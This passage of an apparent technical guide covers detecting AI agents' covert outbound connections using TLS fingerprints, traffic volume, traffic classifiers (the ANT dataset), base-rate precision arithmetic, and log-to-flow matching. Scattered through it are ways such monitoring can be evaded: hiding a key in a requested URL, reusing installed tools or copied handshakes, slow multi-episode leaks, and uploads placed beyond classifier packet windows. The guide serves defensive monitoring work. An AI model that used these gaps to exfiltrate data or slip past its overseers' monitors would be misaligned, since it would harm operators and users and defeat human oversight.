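A fingerprint is much more useful for finding unexpected software. Containers usually start from an image, a fixed set of files that the developer chooses. If the image contains only a Node.js harness, Python and curl, a connection with a typical Go fingerprint deserves investigation. APNIC recommends the same approach for networks whose software rarely changes, for example when a Python fingerprint suddenly appears on a network that runs only email servers.

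To build the list of expected fingerprints, an operator could:

1. Start the image in a test environment and make TLS connections with every program that can open them.
2. Include reconnections, connections to bare IP addresses and any use of QUIC (a newer transport protocol), since each can change the code.
3. Repeat the process whenever the image changes, because an updated library may send a different ClientHello.

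The method works best for agents that cannot install software. A coding agent may download a tool written in Go as part of its normal work, and the new fingerprint would raise a false alarm. The operator could check the alert against the packages the agent installed, but malware may have arrived in one of those packages.

Malware can also avoid the alarm by using the Python or curl already in the image, or by copying another program's ClientHello. A copied ClientHello can be inconsistent with other information about the client. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) treats a client labeled as Chrome on an iPhone, but with a different library's handshake, as a strong sign of impersonation or automation. That label is usually in an encrypted header, but an operator with a host sensor could look for a process named curl with a Go program's fingerprint.

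The first part of a JA4 code contains an "i" instead of a "d" if the client did not name a server, which often means that it connected directly to an IP address. This can support the test for missing name lookups when the machine's DNS records are incomplete.

A related method, JA4SSH, summarises packet sizes and counts in SSH connections such as ROME's tunnel, by default every 200 packets. In APNIC's examples, the typical packet is 36 bytes in an ordinary interactive session and 76 bytes in a reverse shell, where the person typing commands is at the far end. JA4SSH might therefore have detected someone controlling the machine through ROME's tunnel, but the published account does not establish that anyone did.

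### Use volume to catch large transfers

Traffic volume does not depend on which client made the connection, so it can reveal some transfers that a fingerprint cannot. In the dataset collected by Li and colleagues, 853 episodes of assessing scientific evidence produced 8.47 gigabytes of traffic, or about 9.9 megabytes each. A 40-byte access key is about four millionths of an average episode's traffic. Even if sending the key over its own connection took 5 kilobytes, including the handshake and headers, it would add only 0.05%. If the agent put the key in the address of a page it was already going to request, there would be no extra connection.

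A copied database would be much easier to find, because uploading 50 megabytes would produce about five times the average traffic of the whole episode. But coding episodes in the same dataset averaged about 65 megabytes, so a limit suitable for them could miss the database. The operator should set a separate limit for each kind of task and base it on the spread between episodes, since an average does not show how much harmless episodes vary.

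Measuring a smaller part of the traffic makes the test more sensitive. Calls to the model accounted for 57% of the traffic in the evidence-assessment episodes, and excluding them leaves about 4.2 megabytes per episode. Counting only uploads to other destinations would leave less. A 2-megabyte file might then stand out, but a 40-byte key still would not, and any cap on outbound volume would miss it too.

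An agent could also leak a large file slowly. If 1,000 episodes each sent 50 kilobytes of the database, each would exceed the average by only 0.5%, so the operator should also add up uploads to each destination over days or weeks, across all agents that contact it.

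## What tests on real agent traffic have found

Researchers trained and tested the detectors described so far mainly on malware and ordinary web traffic. Since 2025, several groups have recorded encrypted traffic from AI agents and measured how much it reveals. They can often tell which agent is running or what kind of work it is doing, but nobody has yet shown that the same methods can detect a connection the agent should not be making.

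### The ANT dataset

Li and colleagues released their recordings of agent traffic in October 2026 as a dataset called ANT (Agent Network Traffic). They ran Claude Code with three models, and OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code with one each. The agents' session logs and the packet captures were timed by the same clock, so the team could match traffic to what each agent was doing.

The agents worked on 20 kinds of task. Seventeen were harmless, such as fixing bugs in real software projects, answering questions from the web and booking trains in a simulated office. The other three were malicious:

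- writing code for techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods
- trying to break out of a restricted Python environment
- attacking Juice Shop, a web application that its developers made vulnerable on purpose for training.

The table gives averages calculated from the published totals. A step is a stretch of work with one aim, such as a web search.

| Kind of work | Episodes | Flows per episode | Megabytes per episode | Steps per episode |
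|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code and analysing data | 516 | 40 | 65 | 17 |
| Answering general questions | 1,014 | 88 | 16 | 9 |
| Assessing scientific evidence | 853 | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| Operating applications | 315 | 219 | 47 | 24 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 416 | 132 | 74 | 23 |

Harmless work varies so much that simple counts are of little use for detecting misuse. Coding episodes opened the fewest flows but moved more data than any other harmless kind. Misuse episodes opened more flows than coding episodes but fewer than episodes of operating applications, so no single limit on the number of flows would separate misuse from harmless work.

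### High accuracy, low recall

The test of 13 traffic classifiers used 189 harmless episodes and 20 malicious ones. The researchers hid the IP addresses so that classifiers could not memorise which servers went with which task. Every classifier scored above 90% accuracy, but seven detected fewer than half of the malicious episodes.

A classifier that flagged nothing would still score 90.4%, because so few of the episodes are malicious. The table shows eight of the 13 classifiers, with counts calculated from the published rates. The first five classify each flow and then combine the results, while the other three process the packets of an episode as one sequence.

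| Classifier | Classifies | Accuracy | Malicious episodes caught (of 20) | Harmless episodes flagged (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowLens | Flows | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC | Flows | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| NetMamba | Flows | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion | Flows | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| TrafficFormer | Flows | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| AWF | Episodes | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | Episodes | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |
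| Tik-Tok | Episodes | 98.1% | At least 16 | At most 4 |

AWF is as accurate as a detector that never flags anything, because it caught three malicious episodes and wrongly flagged three harmless ones.

The results for each malicious task explain most of the gap. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer detected nearly all the attacks on Juice Shop but none of the malicious code writing or sandbox escapes. Each detected only five or six episodes, so the Juice Shop attacks probably made up about six of the 20.

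An agent attacking a website sends scans and malformed requests across the network, so its flows look different from normal browsing. When an agent writes malicious code, it calls the model, edits files and runs tests as it would for any other program, and encryption hides the harmful text.

Even so, four of the methods that read whole episodes (Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM) did fairly well on all three malicious tasks. According to Li and colleagues, these tasks differed visibly from normal coding mainly in repeated attempts to get round restrictions, further calls to the model and changes of strategy. These differences make the sequence of flows look unusual, even though each flow may look ordinary on its own.

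#### Why neither approach suits a single upload

The flow classifiers can miss a covert channel because of how they combine results across an episode. NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer use a majority vote, labelling an episode harmless if most of its flows look harmless. This can work for a web attack that produces dozens of hostile flows. But a covert upload might be one flow out of 89, and the episode would then be labelled harmless even if the classifier recognised that flow perfectly. YaTC and FlowLens average the scores of all the flows, which similarly dilutes the effect of a single hostile one.

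The team chose each of these rules for its accuracy on a separate set of episodes, which favors rules that raise few alerts. An operator looking for covert uploads should instead alert on the most suspicious flow in an episode, although this will produce more false alarms.

The methods that classify whole episodes have a different weakness, which is that they ignore the later packets in long ones. Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok read only the first 5,000 packets, and the others read at most the first 10,000. An average ANT episode contains 33 megabytes of traffic, or at least 22,000 packets if none is larger than the usual 1,500 bytes. An upload near the end of an episode that size would never reach the classifier.

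Deep Fingerprinting also ignores packet sizes and times, and uses only the direction of each packet. It still caught 17 of the 20 malicious episodes, which suggests that the sequence of incoming and outgoing packets carries a lot of information. But sending a small file might add only a few outgoing packets to thousands of others, which could be hard to detect from direction alone.

#### How far to trust the results

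Twenty malicious episodes is a small sample. Catching 17 of them is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

The team's data split probably helped the classifiers too. ANT contains 659 distinct problems, each run an average of about five times, and the team randomly assigned episodes within each task to training and test sets, so runs of the same problem could appear in both. All three kinds of misuse also appeared in training, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the Juice Shop exercise without learning anything general about attacks. EarlyCrow's harder test was stricter in this respect because it used malware families absent from training.

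Li and colleagues add that they collected part of the traffic in controlled local environments for ethical reasons, so its timing may differ from that of agents in normal use.

### Recognising the kind of work

The classifiers also sorted the same 209 episodes into the five kinds of work. Accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 72.7%, and NetMamba scored highest. Labeling every episode "general questions" would have scored 34.4%.

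The most common mistake was to confuse assessing scientific evidence with answering general questions. Across all 13 classifiers, 35.1% of evidence episodes were classified as general questions, and 22.8% of general-question episodes were classified as evidence assessment. In both tasks, the agent searches, reads pages and writes an answer.

The team then retrained eight of the classifiers on parts of the traffic. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points when they used only the calls to the model, and fell by 4.3 points when they used everything except those calls. The calls to the model are therefore the most useful traffic for identifying the kind of work an agent is doing. But an operator who controls the harness already knows the task, so excluding these calls from a search for stray connections should lose little useful information.

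Recognising individual steps was harder. The team sorted the steps into 47 groups, such as searching, reading files and installing software. The eight classifiers put between 35.5% and 46.2% of the test steps in the right group, while always answering "search" would have scored about 25%. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the test steps but more than 91% of each classifier's correct answers.

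This is discouraging for monitoring, because the steps that matter most for security are often rare. The test set contained three file downloads and ten attempts to use credentials. None of the 47 group names refers to uploading files or stealing data, so the results don't directly measure how well either can be recognised.

### No labelled data on covert connections

In ANT, "malicious" describes the task the researchers gave the agent. The agent attacking Juice Shop made its connections to carry out its instructions. A covert channel usually involves one harmful connection during an otherwise harmless task. If a bug-fixing agent in ANT had leaked an access key, the dataset would still have labelled the whole episode harmless.

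No public dataset appears to label covert outbound connections within recorded agent traffic. The field is new, and Li and colleagues believe that ANT is the first dataset devoted to traffic from agents running on the user's side. The closest to a labelled dataset is probably *Silent Egress*, in which Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent leaking data in a local test environment, but they used only one small model and one fixed task. Sohail addressed compromised agents directly, but used generated traffic.

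There is therefore no reliable recall figure for covert agent connections. A vendor that quotes one should be able to explain what the harmful examples were and who recorded them.

### What outsiders can learn from the same signals

Two other projects measured what an eavesdropper could learn from agent and model traffic. Both studied classifiers as attacks on privacy, but their results also indicate how much information a monitor could get from the same traffic.

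#### AgentPrint

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a classifier called AgentPrint. It observes the traffic between a user and an agent that runs on a provider's servers, such as an assistant for finding research papers or drawing diagrams. It does not observe the traffic between the agent and the websites it contacts.

The method has three steps:

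1. Ask each agent to suggest requests that fit its abilities, then refine them using its documentation. A casual question might never trigger the agent's tools, and would leave little to recognise.
2. Divide the resulting traffic into short time slices, and count the packets and bytes in each.
3. Train a neural network on these counts.

AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents a user was talking to with an F1 score of 0.866, averaged over the agents. The score stayed above 0.80 when the test included agents that were not in the training data. AgentPrint also sorted traffic into five types of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. Image generation, for example, produced a text description, a wait and then a large burst of data. These figures probably overstate performance in everyday use, since the researchers designed the requests to bring out each agent's distinctive functions.

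They then guessed each person's occupation from the list of agents that person talks to. They divided occupations into 12 categories and counted a guess as correct if the true category was among the top three, which choosing at random would achieve 25% of the time. The method succeeded 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, and 58.9% of the time for simulated users across all 923 occupations. For 49 real people, it succeeded 69.1% of the time, based on their preferences among agents.

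#### The cloud benchmark

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, from September 2026, covers both chats with a single model and teams of agents. Although the benchmark is about cloud services, the researchers ran open models on their own hardware.

The chat test used 60,000 recordings, made by sending each of 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times. A random forest identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. Most of the information was in the bursts, or runs of consecutive packets in one direction. In one test, burst measurements alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all the features together. The classifier could also distinguish two models built on the same base model, because further training had changed how one of them answered.

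It was worse at recognising the type of prompt. It reached 76.7% accuracy across six types, but the task was made easier by request length, since longer requests tended to belong to particular types. Using only the responses, it reached 67.4%, compared with 16.7% by chance. One of the six types was adversarial requests, the benchmark's closest label to harmful activity.

The researchers also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, such as research, coding and contract analysis. A classifier using all the features identified the task about 85% of the time, and the best reported figure is 90.7%. With traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team coordinated.

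Classifier performance depended heavily on how the agents were coordinated. Some teams had a central planner, while in others every agent could talk to every other. A classifier scored 83% when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but 52% when trained on one and tested on the other. If an operator reorganises a team of agents, a classifier trained on the old traffic will therefore probably do much worse, even if the tasks stay the same.

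Recognising the model might help to find covert connections if malware on an agent's host relayed its orders through the same AI provider, because the bursts could show that a second model was in use. This would be a weak clue, because the benchmark's classifier only had to choose from a known list of models, and a change to the provider's software could alter the bursts.

#### Privacy

An internet provider, or anyone who controls a hotel's Wi-Fi, can record the same packet sizes and times as an employer's sensor. Zhang and colleagues say that regular use of a diagnostic agent, for example, could reveal that someone is a doctor or is ill. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers could use methods like theirs to infer what people do in private.

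An operator who keeps months of flow records is storing sensitive information about employees, even if the records contain no message content. The operator should limit access to the records and delete them once the longest detection window has passed.

Protecting users from eavesdroppers can also make monitoring harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding dummy packets, sending data in batches or reshaping the traffic, all of which would hide traffic patterns from the operator's sensor at the network edge as well as from eavesdroppers. Making packet sizes uniform would not be enough to conceal the work, since a classifier in the cloud benchmark that used no sizes or volumes still recognised the team's task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. None of these measures hides the destination from a host sensor or an egress proxy, so an operator who uses either can protect users'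 traffic and still monitor where it goes.

### Behavioural twins

*Detecting Shadow AI*, published by Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis in November 2026, is about finding AI agents that employees run on Windows laptops without permission, but its main argument applies to any detector that ignores the names of programs and services.

They divide everything observable about a running program p into two parts:

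x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, which includes the processes it starts, the pattern of its commands, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. The other part, ι(p), is its identity, meaning anything that names a particular product or service, such as a software publisher, a package, a server name or a provider's address range.

A detector that uses only behaviour gives the same result for an agent and for a non-agent program that behaves identically. It must therefore either miss the agent or wrongly flag the other program.

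For example, a script might contact a model service every five seconds and run a shell command each time. Another script might contact a package index just as often to check for new releases, and also run a shell command each time. More training data would not help a detector separate the two, because it would have no difference between them to learn.

Canale and Soulis rightly call this statement trivial. The practical question is how often ordinary software produces nearly the same traffic as an agent.

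#### The test

One test used 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, all run on one laptop. Each agent was a short script that contacted a service, usually a real AI provider. Most of the agents also ran shell commands. Three of the harmless workloads used the same scripts as the agents but contacted two package registries and a Microsoft service. Five were common developer jobs, such as installing packages and building programs. The last ran version-control commands in a loop, with a setting that normally points programs to an AI service.

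They compared two behavioural rules with their own program, Agent Detector. The first rule flags an interpreter, such as Python, that has a connection to port 443 and has started a shell. The second applies the same two conditions to any process. The table shows what each flagged in most of five runs with standard user rights.

| Detector | Agents caught (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other harmless workloads flagged (of 6) |
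|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The other false alarm was an npm package installation, which downloads files and runs scripts much as an agent does. On the author's laptop, the any-process rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer. Programs that behave much like agents therefore seem to be common on developers' machines.

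Agent Detector first tries to identify the service at the other end of each connection. It looks for the remote address in the Windows DNS cache, a temporary list of recent lookups, or in the address ranges that providers use only for their own services. It then compares the result with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. If a process contacts one of these services and has also started a shell, the program reports a probable agent. It checks for the shell because ordinary chat programs contact models too. Agent Detector also searches for installed AI tools and their configuration files, which can reveal an agent that is not running.

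#### Limits of the test

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy. The score comes from a second run of the same test, after the correction of two faults that the first run had exposed. Each agent was also scanned within seconds of starting, when the DNS cache still held the provider's name.

In a longer experiment, four agents kept their connections open to providers that share addresses with other services. After about five minutes, Agent Detector could no longer identify any of the providers because the cache entries had expired. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. Another agent, which connected only now and then, appeared in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. Agent Detector also missed an agent that used an unlisted relay server, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside a Linux virtual machine.

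These failures come mostly from checking connections at intervals and working out names afterwards. An operator who runs known agents can avoid many of them by logging each connection and name lookup as it happens.

The test was also unfair to the behavioural rules because they checked only which processes were running and whether a connection existed, and ignored packet sizes and timing. The synthetic agents used invalid access keys, so they never received a streamed reply from a model, and their traffic could not have shown the characteristic timing of such replies.

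### How far the argument reaches

Canale and Soulis concede that a richer behavioural detector might separate real agents from real automation. A model streams its reply, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the stream ends. A script that checks for new packages shows neither pattern. Canale and Soulis leave testing such features to future work.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that richer features help. Six web agents, human visitors and three ordinary web crawlers used a test site, and a decision tree identified them with 100% accuracy. But the site, like those that Fayolle and colleagues used, could record details hidden from a network observer, including mouse movements and key presses. The Claude and Gemini agents had almost identical connection settings, so Kang and colleagues needed the agents' behaviour on the page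 to tell them apart. The test also didn't include crawlers that closely resembled the agents.

ANT is better evidence for a network monitor. Its classifiers had little information about identity because the addresses were hidden, yet Tik-Tok detected at least 16 of the 20 malicious episodes. This is consistent with the twin argument, because whether two programs are twins depends on what the detector measures. An agent writing malicious code may be the twin of an agent writing a normal program if the classifier examines one flow at a time, but a classifier that examines the whole episode can distinguish them by the repeated attempts and changes of strategy.

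Measuring more behaviour therefore helps when the unwanted activity changes the course of an episode, as an attack on a website or a long attempt to escape a sandbox does, but a covert upload may change almost nothing. Suppose two agents do the same work and then each upload a 20-kilobyte file, one to the company's own server and the other to a stranger's. Their packet sizes, timing and processes could all match, so a classifier with no access to the destination could not tell them apart.

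Hiding the addresses made sense for ANT, which measures how much the shape of traffic reveals. A monitor looking for covert connections should instead keep every address and server name it can get. It can then use the shape of the episode as supporting evidence, for example when an upload to a new server follows an unusual run of failed attempts.

If both agents upload the file to GitHub, the visible name is also the same, so the operator needs to know which repository each agent used and whether its task allowed the upload.

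## Work out how many alerts will be false

The proportion of a detector's alerts that are real depends on its recall, its false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful. Published tests report recall and the false positive rate, but the base rate depends on where the operator uses the detector. Covert connections are probably rare among an organisation's agent episodes, so even a detector that did well in a test can produce mostly false alerts.

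### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the precision to expect:

Precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F), where p is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false positive rate.

The term pR is the share of all items that are harmful and flagged, and (1 − p)F is the share that are harmless and flagged.

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such probabilities, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do.

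Axelsson then considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that flagged all 20 records would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only 2% of its alerts would be real. Recall matters much less, since at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, reducing it from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from about 66% to 58%.

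Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

### Ten bad episodes in 10,000

In tests by Li and colleagues, Deep Fingerprinting caught 17 of 20 malicious episodes and flagged 2 of 189 harmless ones. Suppose an operator's agents run 10,000 episodes, 10 of them malicious. At the same rates, the detector would catch 8.5 malicious episodes on average and flag about 106 harmless ones, so only 7% of its alerts would be real. In the tests, 89% of alerts were real because nearly one episode in ten was malicious.

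The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Bad episodes in 10,000 | Caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 850 | 95 | 90% |
| 100 | 85 | 105 | 45% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 106 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 106 | 0.8% |

The last row may be the most realistic for some agents. Cohere observed the unwanted behaviour of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in fewer than one call in 100,000. If an episode contains nine calls, fewer than one episode in 11,000 would include it.

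With ten bad episodes, catching all of them would raise precision to only 9%. To make half the alerts real, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate from the 1.1% measured in the test to 0.085%.

All of this assumes the detector would catch 85% of covert connections, but the test did not measure that rate, and the true rate could be far lower.

### No false alarms in a small test

Five of the classifiers that Li and colleagues tested flagged none of the 189 harmless episodes, but a false positive rate of up to about 1.6% is still reasonably compatible with that result. If a classifier's true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 189 independent episodes is (1 − p)¹⁸⁹, which is 5% when p is about 1.6%.

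A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate at about 3/n after n harmless items with no false alarm. Here, that is 3/189, or again 1.6%. For 10,000 episodes, a classifier with a measured rate of zero could therefore raise anywhere from no false alerts to about 160. FlowLens, one of the five, would catch about two of the ten bad episodes at the recall it achieved in the test.

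The estimate for Deep Fingerprinting is also very uncertain. Two false alarms in 189 episodes are compatible with a true rate of 0.13% to 3.8%, or 13 to 377 false alerts in the example above. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because the test set could contain several runs of the same problem, which provide less information than the same number of unrelated episodes.

By the same rule, an operator needs about 300 harmless episodes without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

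### Check what each rate counts

Papers differ in what they count when they report a false positive rate. EarlyCrow's rate of 0.74% on unseen APT malware is a share of host–destination pairs. If the agents run 1,000 episodes a day and each episode contacts 20 destinations, there are 20,000 pairs and about 148 false alerts a day. Mistaking the figure for a rate per episode would give an estimate of about seven.

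If errors on different pairs were independent, about 14% of harmless episodes would contain at least one false alert. In practice, errors are likely to cluster. If EarlyCrow wrongly flags one popular documentation site, it may raise an alert in every episode that visits the site, but the operator can stop all of these alerts by adding a single exception for that site.

The number of pairs also depends on what the sensor counts as a host. The calculation counts each episode as a separate host, as a sensor in each episode's network namespace would. If all the episodes share one server and visit mostly the same sites, a sensor that counts the server as one host will record far fewer pairs. But EarlyCrow classifies a pair again whenever it communicates in a later time window, so a long-running agent has more chances to cause a false alert.

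The false positive rate also depends on the test. *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* reports a rate of 0.93% for detecting both APT malware and botnets without decryption, which would mean 186 false alerts a day.

The next table converts published rates into daily false alerts for 1,000 harmless episodes, each with 20 destinations and 89 flows.

| Detector | Published rate | Share of | False alerts a day |
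|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 1.1% | Episodes | 11 |
| EarlyCrow | 0.74% | Host–destination pairs | 148 |
| Clustering of malicious TLS flows | 0.032% | Flows left after removing popular sites | Up to 28 |
| Barradas and colleagues' classifier of application data | 0.22% to 0.58% | TLS 1.3 flows | Up to 196 to 516 |

The clustering method has by far the lowest rate, but it could produce more false alerts than Deep Fingerprinting because an episode contains so many flows. The last two rows are upper limits because some flows are not TLS connections and the clustering method would discard connections to popular sites.

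Labels can also be applied to the wrong unit. *SoK: How Are Flows Labeled?* (Huang and Yang, 2026) examined 14 benchmark datasets for encrypted traffic. Six of them copied a label from something larger, such as a whole browsing session, onto every flow inside it. If researchers labeled agent traffic this way, a routine package download during a malicious episode would count as malicious while an identical download during a harmless episode would not, and no classifier could separate the two because their flows are the same.

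Huang and Yang calculated the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class) that any classifier could achieve from packet measurements alone. For the public datasets with copied labels, it was between 56% and 76%. When they relabelled 73,373 sessions in one dataset using evidence for each connection, their measure of conflicting labels fell from 0.42 to 0.017, although the traffic was the same. Operators comparing rates per flow therefore also need to know whether the researchers labelled each flow individually.

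### Why results get worse outside the laboratory

The calculations so far assume that a detector makes errors at the same rate in use as in its test. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that this is especially unlikely in intrusion detection. Machine learning works best at recognising things similar to its training examples, but security teams often want to find attacks that nobody has recorded. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, and good test data is scarce. Errors also do more harm than they would in recommending books, because every false alert takes up an analyst's time. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to focus on a narrow, well-defined set of attacks, as Alageel and Maffeis did with EarlyCrow.

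Measurements from recent audits support the argument. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) retested YaTC and NetMamba, two of the classifiers that Li and colleagues used. Yu and Lin's team first split the flows at random, so the same machines could appear in both the training and test data. They then kept all connections opened by any one machine on the same side of the split. The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the classes.

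| Dataset | Classifier | Random split | Unseen machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN (applications, with and without a VPN) | YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% |
| ISCXVPN | NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% |
| USTC-TFC (malware and ordinary software) | YaTC | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| USTC-TFC | NetMamba | 98.7% | 75.4% |

The classifiers had apparently learned a lot about particular machines, which would not help on a new network. Hiding addresses and other identifiers reduces this problem but does not remove it. In another of the team's experiments, sharing source addresses between training and test data raised accuracy by 32 to 33 percentage points when identifiers were visible and by about 8 points when they were hidden. A similar effect may have raised the results on ANT, even though addresses were hidden, because all the traffic came from two servers.

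*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models that learn their own representation of traffic performed poorly without the shortcuts in their datasets. Some shortcuts are easy to overlook. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) found that combinations of port and protocol could give away the application in a widely used dataset, yet researchers often remove only the addresses. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of a TCP timestamp option that identifies mobile apps in some datasets but no longer does so if devices randomise it.

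Old data is another weakness. *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the encrypted-traffic classifiers it reviewed had used some unencrypted traffic by mistake, because their designers relied on datasets from before 2018. The review covers classifiers that read raw packet bytes, so it is weaker evidence about those that use only packet sizes and times.

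Li and colleagues defend their use of controlled environments partly by pointing to CIC-IDS2017, an intrusion dataset that also came from a testbed, but that dataset has documented flaws. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) describes systematic errors in how the dataset's creators assembled and labelled flows, and cites evidence that such errors substantially change measured performance. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds that the attacks and the harmless traffic took place at unrealistically separate times. A testbed can still be useful for comparing classifiers, which was Li and colleagues' purpose, but an operator should not use a testbed's error rates to decide how many analysts to hire.

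### Agents change after the test

Even a rate measured on the operator's own agents will go out of date. A new model may search more often or write longer commands. A new version of the harness may reuse connections that the old one closed, and an updated tool may produce a different TLS fingerprint. If Claude Code stopped delegating web searches to the model provider and contacted search sites itself, each search could add name lookups and new flows to an otherwise identical task.

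This gradual or sudden change in the data is called drift. ANT cannot show how well classifiers perform under drift, because Li and colleagues used only one version each of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and every combination of agent and model could appear in both the training and test data.

A small increase in how much data harmless episodes upload can cause many more false alerts. Suppose the amount uploaded per episode follows a normal distribution, and the operator sets a limit that 1% of harmless episodes exceed. If a new release raises the average by half a standard deviation, 3.4% will exceed the limit. For 1,000 harmless episodes a day, false alerts would rise from 10 to 34.

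A fall in the average is easier to miss than a rise. If the average fell by the same amount, there would be only about two false alerts a day, which might look like an improvement. But an unwanted upload that used to push an episode over the limit might now stay below it.

### Calibrate the detector on the operator's own agents

An operator can replace most of the borrowed figures with local measurements:

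1. Record a baseline for each combination of model, harness version, tools and network settings. Include every kind of task the agents do, and have someone review a sample of episodes to confirm that they are harmless.
2. Replay known-harmless episodes. Feeding stored packets to the detector shows whether a change to the detector has altered its alerts. Running the same tasks again with the current agent shows whether the agent's traffic has changed.
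3. Insert harmless test transfers, such as uploads of a decoy file to a server that the operator owns. Vary the file size, the type of destination and the point in the episode at which the upload happens. Make some transfers with the agent's own tools and others from a separate program, to imitate malware.
4. Choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than the analysts can investigate, then measure how many test transfers the detector catches at that threshold.
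5. Repeat the test before each new release goes into use, and set a new threshold if the results have changed.

An analyst who has four hours a day for alerts and spends half an hour on each can investigate eight a day. This allows a false positive rate of 0.8% per episode if there are 1,000 episodes a day, and 0.08% if there are 10,000. If the operator runs several detectors, the limit of eight applies to their combined alerts.

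To set the threshold for 10,000 episodes a day, the operator could score 10,000 harmless episodes from the baseline and choose a value that only eight of them exceed. The operator should then check the threshold on different episodes, because it usually looks slightly better on the data used to choose it. Live traffic can provide much of this data. If only one episode in 1,000 is bad, the detector's false positive rate is within about 0.1 percentage points of its overall alert rate. That is precise enough to check a target of 0.8%, but for a target of 0.08%, analysts would have to investigate the alerts and exclude the real ones.

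Running more test transfers also makes the recall estimate more precise. Catching 85 of 100 instead of 17 of 20 narrows the likely range for the true recall from 62–97% to 76–91%. These figures apply only to the kinds of transfer the operator tried, and a real attacker may use a different kind.

If recall is too low at the threshold that analysts' time allows, lowering the threshold will produce more alerts than they can read. Requiring two different tests to agree may work better. Two independent tests, each with Deep Fingerprinting's rates, would together catch about seven of the ten bad episodes in 10,000 and raise about one false alert. Real tests are seldom independent, since an unusual but harmless research task may both contact new sites and upload more than normal. The operator should therefore measure the combined rate instead of multiplying the two tests' separate rates.

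When a new release is due, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same tasks. A rise from 10 false alerts to 34 in 1,000 episodes is almost certainly real, while a rise from 10 to 14 could easily be chance. Providers can also change a hosted model without the operator installing anything, so a small fixed set of tasks is worth running every week as well.

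## Compare the traffic with the agent's own records

An agent's developer can use the harness's log of model calls and tool calls to list the connections the agent should have made, whereas a malware hunter has no such list for an office laptop. The operator can then look for traffic that no recorded action explains, even if its timing, size and fingerprint look ordinary. ROME's team compared timestamps in this way after an alert from its firewall, but an operator can compare the records for every episode and match on more than time.

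### How to match flows to tool calls

1. Run each episode in its own network namespace or container.
2. Log every model call and tool call with its start and end times, the process that ran it, the destination it named and the amount of data it sent.
3. Record every flow and name lookup at the edge of the namespace, and use a host sensor to record which process opened each connection.
4. Match each flow to a logged call.
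5. Examine the flows that match nothing.

Separating the episodes works well in practice. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 30 agent sessions, three at a time, each in its own container with its own tracing program. None of the 8,240 system events they recorded ended up in another session's log.

Existing harnesses log part of what the second step needs. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's session files contain each tool call's name, identifier and arguments, followed by a timestamped result. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, defines common names for model calls and tool calls, although AAIF's *agent observability what to track first* describes these names as still experimental in mid-2026. The operator may have to add the process number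 and the size of each request.

A flow matches a call if it meets four conditions:

- **Time:** the flow starts between the call's start and end, allowing for any difference between the clocks.
- **Process:** the call started the process that opened the connection, directly or through other programs.
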